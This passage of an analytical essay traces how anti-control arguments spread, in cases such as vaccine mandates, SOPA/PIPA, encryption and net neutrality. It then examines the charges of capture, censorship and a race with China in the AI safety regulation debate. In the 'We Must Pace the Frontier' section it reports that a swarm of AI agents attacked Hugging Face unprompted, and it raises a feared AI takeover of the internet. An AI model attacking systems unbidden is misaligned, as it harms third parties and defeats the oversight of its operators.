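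The participants were also unusual. Their average age was about 70, 89 per cent were white, and 86 per cent had already had at least one COVID-19 vaccination. "More concerned" meant only scoring above 3 on a 1-to-6 scale, so the group included many people with mild doubts. All the choices were hypothetical. Schafler reports in *New Study Suggests ‘Freedom Framing’ More Effective Than Mandates for Vaccine-Hesitant Americans* that the researchers plan to test next whether the message changes actual vaccination rates.

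That headline is also too strong, because the experiment compared reasons for getting vaccinated voluntarily and didn't test mandates. Someone who gets vaccinated to live more freely may still object to being forced to do it, so the result doesn't show that talk of freedom could win support for a mandate.

### Compulsion and harm to others

Someone can accept all the medical evidence about vaccines and still make a serious case against mandates. An injection can't be undone and occasionally causes serious harm, and a mandate makes people accept that risk partly for the benefit of others. Doctors normally need a patient's free consent, and a worker who agrees in order to keep a job has not consented very freely. A witness in Texas said that "informed consent and mandates cannot coexist". Hardy asks what rights people have left if they can't decide what goes into their own bodies.

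Supporters of mandates reply that refusing a vaccine can harm other people, which Mill's principle allows governments to prevent. Measles spreads to babies too young for the vaccine and to children who can't have it for medical reasons. About 95 per cent of a community must be immune to stop it spreading. Mill also intended his principle for adults, while school requirements concern children. A parent who refuses the measles vaccine risks the child's health as well as the neighbours'.

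An objector can answer that when refusals are rare and scattered, one more unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town adds almost nothing to anyone's risk. But exemptions tend to cluster. The number of Texas children with conscience exemptions rose from 2,314 in 2003 to 44,716 in 2016. In 2025, a measles outbreak centred on west Texas killed two children. Most of the people infected were unvaccinated or had unknown vaccination status. Stricter rules can raise coverage. MMR vaccination rose by 3.3 per cent in California after the state ended non-medical exemptions, according to *Measles resurgence in Texas*.

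The reply is strong for measles and weak for tetanus, which doesn't pass from person to person. COVID-19 is in between, because the vaccines protected people against severe illness much better than they stopped transmission. A person could therefore consistently support the MMR requirement for schools and oppose a COVID-19 requirement at work. Even for measles, a government should have to show that easier access and persuasion wouldn't be enough. *The Importance of Mapping Determinants, Attitudes and Beliefs of Vaccine Hesitancy* argues for a balance between parental autonomy, the law and vaccine coverage that would avoid the need for coercion.

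Supporters can also use the language of rights to argue about harm, as campaigners for smoke-free workplaces did. Houston Press reported that Heather Lacy Cook, a Texan mother of three vaccinated children, told legislators she believed in personal choice. But she said Texas had given countless rights to parents who refuse vaccines, while "my rights are dwindling".

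## Internet freedom: how an argument against control spread, and when it was right

In January 2012 the US Congress abandoned two bills against online piracy after millions of people protested that the bills would censor the internet. The bills were the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Researchers traced how the censorship argument spread, whereas the Facebook study of vaccine opponents counted posts without tracing how arguments passed between pages. The protest is therefore an unusually well-documented case of an anti-control frame spreading with nobody in overall charge.

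### What the bills would have done

Both bills targeted foreign websites that supplied Americans with pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. US courts couldn't reach the people who ran these sites, so the bills would have made American companies cut the sites off. *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* (Yeh, 2012), a report for Congress, describes the procedure. The Attorney General would first get a court order against a site. Internet providers would then have to block it, search engines would have to remove links to it, and payment and advertising companies would have to stop doing business with it.

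Copyright owners would have had narrower powers. Neither bill let them block a site, but SOPA as introduced let them try to cut off its income without going to court. An owner could send a notice to the site's payment and advertising companies, which would have five days to act. This applied to American as well as foreign sites. The definitions were also broad. CDT's *The Stop Online Piracy Act*, an analysis by a digital civil liberties group, pointed out that a foreign site could qualify if it merely "facilitates" criminal infringement, apparently regardless of what its owner intended.

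The bills looked certain to pass. Hollywood, the record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and politicians from both parties supported them. ProPublica's *H.R.3261* lists 31 cosponsors for SOPA, 16 Democrats and 15 Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved PIPA in May 2011 and a similar bill, COICA, six months earlier. Copyright owners had been winning new laws since the 1990s, mostly without public attention. The main obstacle in the Senate was Ron Wyden of Oregon, who twice used a hold, an objection that keeps a bill from going ahead by unanimous consent.

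### From "piracy" to "censorship"

Supporters presented the bills as protection against theft by foreign criminals, with blocking their sites as the remedy. They cited a Chamber of Commerce estimate that copyright piracy cost the US economy $58 billion a year and more than 370,000 jobs. Opponents argued that blocking was itself the problem, which they could do without defending piracy. Google later headed its petition "End piracy, not liberty".

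*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) studied how the argument changed. The researchers started with articles and blog posts that mentioned COICA, SOPA or PIPA. A program followed every link in those pages to find more relevant pages, and repeated this until it found nothing new. With a few additions from Google searches, this produced 9,757 stories from September 2010 to January 2012. The researchers then mapped the links between sites week by week, and used the number of links a site received as a measure of its influence. They also read many of the stories and talked to people involved.

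On 20 September 2010, the day two senators introduced COICA, the technology blog Techdirt called it a bill to "censor" any site that the Justice Department declared a pirate. The only traditional news outlet to cover the bill in its first two weeks was The Hill, a newspaper about Congress. For more than a year, the censorship argument stayed within a fairly small group of technology reporters, campaigners and bloggers. Over the whole period, Techdirt received the most links, 337, followed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, with 315. The *Washington Post* received 86 and the *New York Times* 78.

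Benkler and colleagues call the busier sites an "attention backbone" because those sites passed on arguments from people with small audiences. In September 2010, 87 internet engineers warned the Senate that COICA could fragment the system that matches website names to addresses, and the EFF published their letter. In January 2012, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the $58 billion estimate in detail on Cato's blog. Few sites linked to him directly, but Techdirt and the EFF did, and Reddit users then linked to Techdirt.

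The argument could spread without anyone's approval, and people could oppose the bills for their own reasons. Engineers worried about security, investors about start-ups and libertarians about state power. The word "censorship" was broad enough to cover all these concerns. The left-leaning group Demand Progress worked with Patrick Ruffini, a Republican consultant who had launched a group called Don't Censor the Net. Campaigners tried dozens of websites and petitions and copied the ones that worked. On 22 December 2011, one Reddit user proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that registers web addresses, because it supported SOPA. Go Daddy dropped its support the next day.

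Traditional media amplified this campaign more than they led it. The *New York Times* criticised PIPA in an editorial in June 2011. In November it published an article by Rebecca MacKinnon that compared the bills to China's internet firewall, and many of the campaign's sites linked to it. The newspaper brought this framing to a wider audience and gave campaigners a respectable source to cite.

Television mostly ignored the bills until January. In *Are Social Media Emancipatory or Hegemonic?*, Miranda, Young and Yetgin mention speculation that media companies wanted to keep the public unaware of a bill that would benefit them. But when newspapers and television covered SOPA, they usually reported both sides. In a sample of 75 newspaper articles, 63 per cent included the supporters' account of the problem and 47 per cent included the opponents'. In a sample of 1,500 tweets, 1 per cent included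 the supporters' account and 14 per cent the opponents'. The same researchers wrote in a summary for LSE that people on Twitter and YouTube derided those who defended SOPA. Someone who followed the dispute only on Twitter would therefore have been in much the same position as a participant in a one-sided framing experiment, the kind that produces the largest effects.

The link maps can't show how many readers changed their minds. They also leave out Facebook, Twitter, email and private meetings, so they probably make the campaign look less coordinated than it was.

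### Pictures, blackouts and ready-made tools

Domain names are hard to get angry about, and *Cultural Production of Protest Frames and Tactics* (Yetgin, Young and Miranda, 2012) examines how 23 organisations and websites made the subject easier to grasp. Campaigners drew black bars across text and logos, and circulated pictures of the singer Justin Bieber behind bars. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites replaced their pages with a protest message, which showed users what a blocked website would be like. The blackout may also have provoked reactance by reminding people of a freedom they had, although the protesters themselves had taken it away.

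The sites also helped visitors contact Congress and join the protest. Tumblr connected its users to their representatives by phone, leading to 87,834 calls during a smaller protest in November and about 140,000 more in January. Wikipedia estimated that more than eight million people used its tool for looking up their members of Congress. WordPress users shared 21 plug-ins that let bloggers with no technical skill black out their sites or add a banner in minutes. Fight for the Future, a campaign group founded months earlier, also wrote and distributed blackout software.

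Yetgin and colleagues concluded that organisations did more to raise awareness when they let people experience censorship instead of only describing or picturing it. They based this on the share of tweets mentioning each organisation that were about SOPA. Their figures only partly support the conclusion. Wikipedia and Reddit, which blacked out their pages, scored 4.5 and 4.4 per cent. But the EFF, which the researchers classified as not having blacked out its site, scored 5.0 per cent, and Craigslist, which did black out its American sites, scored 0.2. People mostly mention Craigslist because they are buying or selling something, so the measure depends as much on an organisation's usual audience as on its tactics.

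In a Zogby poll of likely voters on 10–12 January, before the blackout, about 60 per cent had heard of SOPA. Of those, 68 per cent opposed it as an infringement of First Amendment rights, while 19 per cent said it was needed to protect intellectual property. Each answer combined a position with a reason, so it's impossible to tell from the poll how many opponents had some other objection.

The effect on Congress was much clearer. On 18 January, by ProPublica's count, 80 members publicly supported the bills and 31 opposed them. A day later there were 65 supporters and 101 opponents. Since the number of supporters fell by only 15, most of the new opponents had probably taken no public position before. The protest seems to have worked mainly by making obscure bills politically risky for uncommitted members to vote for, and less by converting supporters. On 20 January the leaders responsible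 for each bill postponed it indefinitely.

### What the technology companies contributed

Supporters of the bills made their own charge of capture, saying that Google and Facebook had simply beaten Hollywood at lobbying. Some evidence supports this. Nine internet companies, including Google, Facebook and Twitter, wrote to Congress against SOPA in November 2011. According to Miranda and colleagues, technology industry leaders asked Fight for the Future for protest ideas that month, and the group proposed a blackout. Google linked to its own petition from its home page, and more than seven million people signed. Sifry (2022), in *Jan 18, 2012*, recalls that Google was also an energetic funder of digital rights groups in those years.

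But campaigners had used the censorship frame for over a year before the largest companies joined in. Google received 64 links in the Benkler study, less than a fifth of Techdirt's total. Facebook, Twitter and eBay opposed SOPA but didn't black out their sites. Wikipedia, the most prominent site that did, belongs to a non-profit foundation, and more than 1,800 of its contributors debated the decision. The companies probably didn't create the frame, but they brought it to far more people than the early campaigners could have reached. Nobody can say whether the campaign would have won without the protest message on Google's home page.

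Nothing similar has happened on that scale since. The writer and EFF campaigner Cory Doctorow told Sifry that technology companies sided with their users in 2012 because they still had to compete for them. Sifry adds that the largest companies now generally prefer to hire lobbyists.

### How much of the censorship charge was true

The charge accurately described much of SOPA's original text. An order to block a site's domain name could take lawful material offline along with pirated material, and copyright owners could threaten an American site's income before any judge had reviewed the evidence. SOPA also covered sites whose operators deliberately avoided confirming that infringement was likely. Critics thought this provision would force sites such as YouTube to police everything their users posted.

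Supporters replied that courts had long ordered people to stop infringing copyright, and that a judge would have to approve any blocking. Maria Pallante, the head of the US Copyright Office, didn't think shutting down a site devoted to infringement was censorship.

Some of the campaign's claims went well beyond the bill's text. Opponents tweeted that it "could shut down Twitter. For real." But the power to block sites applied only to foreign ones, and Twitter was neither foreign nor designed for piracy. The pictures of Bieber had slightly more basis. He had become famous by posting videos of himself singing other people's songs, and SOPA would have increased the penalties for streaming copyrighted work, in some cases even when nobody made money from it. But prosecutors would have had to prove that he infringed wilfully, and they seem very unlikely to have tried.

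On 12 December 2011, SOPA's sponsor, Lamar Smith, proposed a revised version that removed the notice procedure, covered only foreign sites and no longer told internet providers how to block them. Yeh reports that it also ruled out any duty to monitor users. The committee never finished considering this version, and PIPA still let copyright owners sue over American sites. Even so, many people who protested in January were objecting to provisions that Smith had already offered to drop. The charge had become less accurate, partly because it had led him to offer these changes.

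Congress never passed either bill, so the best evidence of their possible effects comes from abroad. British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites since 2011, and the British internet has remained open. Italy's faster system, Piracy Shield, requires providers to block sites within 30 minutes, without involving a judge. In October 2024, an attempt to stop illegal football streams through this system also blocked Google Drive. Judicial review seems to matter more than whether a country blocks sites at all.

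### Encryption

Campaigners against government limits on encryption had a stronger technical case. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves to listen in. Opponents printed stickers that read "Big Brother Inside", a parody of Intel's advertising slogan. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it was.

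That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip also failed to guarantee investigators the access it was designed to give them. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the right key, and the receiving chip checked the block against a 16-bit code. Because the code had only 65,536 possible values, a caller could generate fake blocks until one passed, then hold an encrypted conversation that investigators couldn't unlock. Technically skilled criminals could escape surveillance, while ordinary users' keys would sit in government databases where someone might steal them. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

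The United States also classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in about eight days using computers he had access to at work. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The government relaxed the controls substantially in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which their software still supported. This left Americans vulnerable, as well as the foreigners whose security the rule was meant to weaken.

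The dispute between Apple and the FBI in 2016 was less one-sided. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, said the software would amount to a back door into any iPhone. The order covered one phone, and Apple could have kept the software on its own premises. But the same legal argument would have applied to other phones, and prosecutors in Manhattan alone had about 175 they couldn't open. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside party found another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

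Polls taken within days of each other gave opposite results:

| Poll, February 2016 | With the FBI | With Apple | What the question told people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 51% | 38% | The FBI called access important to its investigation; Apple said unlocking the phone could endanger other users' information |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 35% | 46% | Apple feared that it would have to help in cases unrelated to national security, and that hackers would benefit |

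Pew gave both sides' reasons, while Ipsos gave only Apple's. Pew also asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, which sounds much easier than writing new software to defeat the phone's protections. Pew interviewed people by telephone and Ipsos surveyed them online, so wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, either side could have claimed public support that week.

### Net neutrality

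Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Both sides used anti-control frames. Supporters said that without the rules, cable companies would control what people could see online. Senator Ted Cruz, an opponent, called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet".

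When the FCC voted to repeal the rules in December 2017, CNN's website announced the "end of the Internet as we know it". Senate Democrats later warned that people would get the internet one word at a time. The repeal took effect in June 2018, but providers didn't start selling access to websites in bundles, speeds kept rising, and most users would have noticed no change. The opposite prediction, that the government would take over the internet, had also failed to come true in the three years the rules were in force.

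More modest warnings held up better. Researchers at Northeastern University found in 2019 that American mobile carriers were slowing down video, though some had been doing it before the repeal. The repeal was also a poor test of an internet without rules, because providers still had good reason to behave. People were watching them, California and several other states passed their own net neutrality laws, and providers knew that a later FCC might restore the federal rules. The FCC did restore them in 2024, but a court struck them down in January 2025.

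The same dispute shows how easily someone can fake the spread of a frame. The FCC received about 22 million public comments on the repeal, and nearly 80 per cent of them were fake. Sifry blames a secret campaign funded by the broadband industry. The New York attorney general's 2021 investigation found that the industry had funded about 8.5 million fake comments against the rules, but also that a college student had submitted 7.7 million fake comments in favour of them.

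### Checking an anti-control claim

These cases suggest four questions to ask when someone says that a safety rule is really a means of control:

- Does the text of the rule permit the feared use? SOPA's first version let copyright owners go after an American site's income without a judge, but it gave nobody the power to block Twitter. Readers have to check again whenever the text changes. They should also ask what a ruling would allow in later cases, which was the main issue in the Apple dispute.
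- Do independent experts agree? Blaze's finding was easy to test, and the National Research Council's committee had seen the government's secret evidence. Experts can establish that a back door weakens security. How much security to give up to catch a murderer isn't a technical question, and cryptographers have no special authority on it.
- Who gains? Google stood to gain from SOPA's defeat, and Apple sells phones partly on their privacy, yet both made some sound arguments. The other side's interests need the same scrutiny, since the Chamber of Commerce had an interest in the $58 billion figure.
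- What happened after adoption or repeal? Net neutrality did worst here, because its supporters had made a dramatic prediction that anyone could check within a year.

The question about what happened afterwards is the easiest to misuse, because a law can turn out well thanks to the safeguards its critics demanded. A film industry representative told Congress in 2011 that many of SOPA's critics had also predicted disaster from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and that the internet had since grown "by leaps and bounds". But that law also shielded websites from liability for what their users posted if they removed infringing material when asked, and the EFF credits this protection with much of the growth.

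Sometimes it isn't possible to wait and see. Congress could have repealed SOPA if it had gone badly, but nobody can recall an open-weight AI model once people have downloaded it. In such cases, people have to rely more on the text of a proposal, the views of experts, the interests involved and whatever other countries have already tried.

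## The charges against AI safety rules, and who makes them

In June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the three main charges against AI safety rules in a single essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that some AI companies wanted regulation to form a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He warned that the people who had restricted speech on social media would do the same to AI. And he thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate the technology.

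The claims about cartels and speech are anti-control frames. The claim about China mainly concerns consequences, though the same speakers often make all three.

### How the charges began

Andreessen borrowed the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported American bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. This version of the capture charge allows that many safety campaigners are sincere. Andreessen was less generous that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies.

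He had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing is a much higher barrier to newcomers than a duty to report, because they can't operate without a licence. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun and many other researchers also signed a statement, hosted by Mozilla, arguing that open models are safer because more people can examine them. Meta was releasing its own models openly, so LeCun's employer also stood to benefit from the argument.

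The dispute reached California's legislature in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had received investment from Andreessen's firm, argued that the bill would hurt start-ups, academics and open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

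### Sacks and Anthropic

Sacks wrote his October 2025 post about fear-mongering in response to a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors.

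Clark asked for very little regulation, though. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour, social and religious groups, and he urged the public to force developers to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving AI systems. None of that would keep a start-up out of the market. Another passage gives Sacks's suspicion more support. In it, Clark predicted a crisis and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A reader who distrusts Anthropic could take this as a plan to exploit fear, but it is also a fairly ordinary observation about when legislatures act.

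Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is only an experienced reporter's impression, but he also quoted a critic, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried. Shapira thought this made the company hypocritical, because its example made it acceptable for anyone to build AI.

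Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. Nolan reported that he pointed to the White House's recent approval of the company's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Amodei replied on 21 October with a statement about "inaccurate claims". He stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should help people, for example through medicine, while its makers minimised harmful uses. He also defended SB 53 by pointing to its exemption, which Anthropic had supported, for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

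The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post as AI czar. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks observed that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported the exchange, but the remark attributed to Amodei remains second-hand.

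In response to the capture charge, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it favours exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians were too quick to see capture in any regulation, while people elsewhere tended to see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought which view was right depended on the content of the regulation.

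Sacks answered that any regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers went ahead. This likens a rule on a few companies to an annoyance that nearly every American adult remembers. The comparison fits a licensing scheme such as Altman's 2023 proposal quite well, but not SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for permission.

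Kahn replied that more than 3,000 restaurants still compete in San Francisco despite plenty of regulation. He granted that large chains probably find compliance easier. The analogy is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the AI industry has far fewer competitors to lose.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The following month, Amodei (2026) went further than Clark, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm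 could take over the internet.

He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
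- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step runs into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support. Sacks responded by telling the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He also questioned METR's independence and rejected any approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Within days, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeated the cartel accusation to conservative readers.

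The word "cartel" has some basis, since competitors who jointly limit how fast they improve their products would normally harm customers. But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and the companies may need legal permission to make such an agreement. A company that slows down alone falls behind. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. A government can use both regulation and liability, as the European Union does with its AI Act and, from 9 December 2026, strict liability for software.

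President Trump rejected the slowdown more bluntly. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He then called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy", and said he was guardrail enough, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In that last claim, he accepts that AI needs somebody to control it and disputes only who that should be.

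Writers on the left were suspicious too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless". He quoted venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who guessed that the companies were panicking about cheap Chinese models before selling shares to the public, and that they wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety. But Amodei had said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and OpenAI had just postponed its share sale.

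Karpf (2026) made a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

### Whom the rules would burden

Sacks and Karpf both describe regulatory capture, but Sacks expects rules so strict that start-ups can't comply, while Karpf expects rules so lenient that they barely affect Anthropic. The proposals made since 2023 support Karpf's version better.

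| Proposal | Developers covered | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences, 2023 | Those above a level of capability that he left open | OpenAI proposed them |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Those spending over $100 million on training a model | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it |
| SB 53, passed in 2025 | The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic supported it |
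| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Frontier companies | Anthropic adopted them and asked governments to require them elsewhere |

None of the proposals after 2023 would have required much of a small start-up, which is strong evidence against the claim that these rules are designed to crush small companies. The rules could still affect start-ups indirectly. A young company that grows quickly will eventually cross a revenue threshold, and a threshold set in computing power catches more developers as computing gets cheaper. Many small companies also build on larger companies' open-weight models, so limiting the release of those models would hurt businesses that the law exempts.

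Karpf argues that Anthropic wants the government to mandate testing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost its large competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. However, any company that adopted a good practice before recommending it to others would have the same advantage, so the advantage alone doesn't show a bad motive.

A better test is how a company responds to a rule that would also apply to it. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop a planned new regulator from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislators made some of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company trying to hurt its rivals through regulation would be unlikely to have asked for less of it. Anthropic might have wanted rules it could accept, or it might have thought the bill was badly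 drafted.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would bind Anthropic more tightly. It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. A speed limit would constrain whichever company is ahead, which Karpf thinks is Anthropic, but it would also make that company harder to overtake. In his September essay, Amodei himself presented companies' ability to pace themselves "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as an attraction. How much a speed limit would hurt or protect the leader therefore depends on how fast its rivals would otherwise have caught up.

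With embedded evaluators, the worry is the opposite, that the overseer will be too weak. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires their presence and threatens heavy fines. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less, he expects them to end up applying for those jobs, and if they earn as much, he asks who will be paying them. He cites Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. Amodei's call for governments to require evaluators would answer part of this, but the requirement wouldn't make them independent unless someone other than the AI company chose and paid them.

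### Censorship and surveillance

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) gives the fullest version of the censorship charge. The foundation, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, argues that people increasingly get their information from AI, so whoever decides what counts as "safe" or "aligned" will influence what AI systems tell them. It also argues that some people who worked on disinformation and social media rules are now moving into AI safety.

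Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to restoring or banning Donald Trump's account. They included delaying posts for seven days and making people answer comprehension questions before reading certain content. Two years later he joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation, which covered questions such as how AI assistants should handle disputed viewpoints. The foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mostly by the US government.

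Developers do decide how their models discuss politics, and users seldom know who made those decisions or why, so the premise about influence is sound. But the rest of the case is mostly about people's careers and opinions. It contains no example of an AI safety rule suppressing an answer or giving anyone the power to suppress one. The FRONTIER Act allows a model to be suspended only for imminent catastrophic risks, which gives officials little room to punish a political opinion. Amodei's evaluators would have a vaguer task, since they would help assess a model's "alignment", which includes its values. A law could reduce the risk by stating that evaluators have no authority over lawful political speech.

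The worry about surveillance is about how the rules would be enforced. To stop anyone from training a dangerous model in secret, a government has to know who is using large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. A government could monitor a few hundred data centres without watching ordinary people, but monitoring would become more intrusive if dangerous models became cheap enough to train on equipment that many people own.

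In *Reason*, Matthew Petti objects to enforcement as part of a broader argument against concentrated power. He contends that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and that a ban on uncontrolled research would require tyranny. The public, he argues, would then lose both its understanding of AI and the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. As evidence of where the safety movement is heading, he cites *AI 2027*, a pair of fictional scenarios by AI forecasters. In the happier one, the US government merges the AI laboratories under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. A libertarian can fairly criticize that outcome, but the scenario is not proposed legislation, and the laws in force require far less.

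Petti and the left-wing critics agree that a few companies have too much power but disagree about the remedy. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) compared two open letters from July 2026. In the first, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others called for wider use of open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. More than 1,300 people then signed the second, organised by employees of frontier companies, asking the US government to support an international slowdown. Scott thinks both would serve the industry, because the first would embed AI more deeply in public life and the second could make the companies that build frontier models indispensable to writing the rules for them.

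A reader who comes to believe that AI safety serves big companies could conclude that the government should leave AI alone or regulate the companies much more strictly. Karpf points to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants the commission to enforce existing law more aggressively. Sacks distrusts the same essay as Karpf, but he would regard more aggressive enforcement as a threat to innovation.

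### The race with China

Sacks told a conference in October 2025 that China was the only country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. If he is right, and if the leader in AI gains a lasting military or economic advantage, an American rule that slows American companies could leave everyone living with AI that the Chinese government controls. The rule's supporters would then have made the world less safe by their own standards. This is a serious argument, and accusing the people who make it of greed doesn't answer it.

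People who argue that regulating technology companies would help China often do have something to gain. In about 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced earlier uses of the argument. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 testimony to Congress included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that new antitrust bills would help China, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce later cited the race with China to oppose a privacy bill. The argument deserves some suspicion because it has been used against so many different rules, but it could still be correct about one of them.

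Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, took on the argument directly. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, identified three assumptions behind it:

- A lead in AI lasts. Abiri replied that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- Regulation slows companies down a lot. He replied that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
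- Moving faster makes a country safer. He replied that it spreads dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, to that country's enemies as well.

The reply about lasting leads is the least secure, because a narrow gap can support either side. If Chinese developers are close behind, a short American delay might be enough to lose the lead. And if AI is now accelerating its own development, as Amodei says, a few months could matter more than they did in 2025. Abiri relies heavily on research into environmental rules for evidence of regulation's effect, and those findings may not apply to a rule that makes companies wait. The delay also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety report takes a large developer little time, whereas a speed limit is meant to slow development.

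China also regulates AI, and Kahn notes that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. That weakens the claim that China has no constraints, but labelling rules don't slow the training of frontier models, so they are little evidence of who would win a race.

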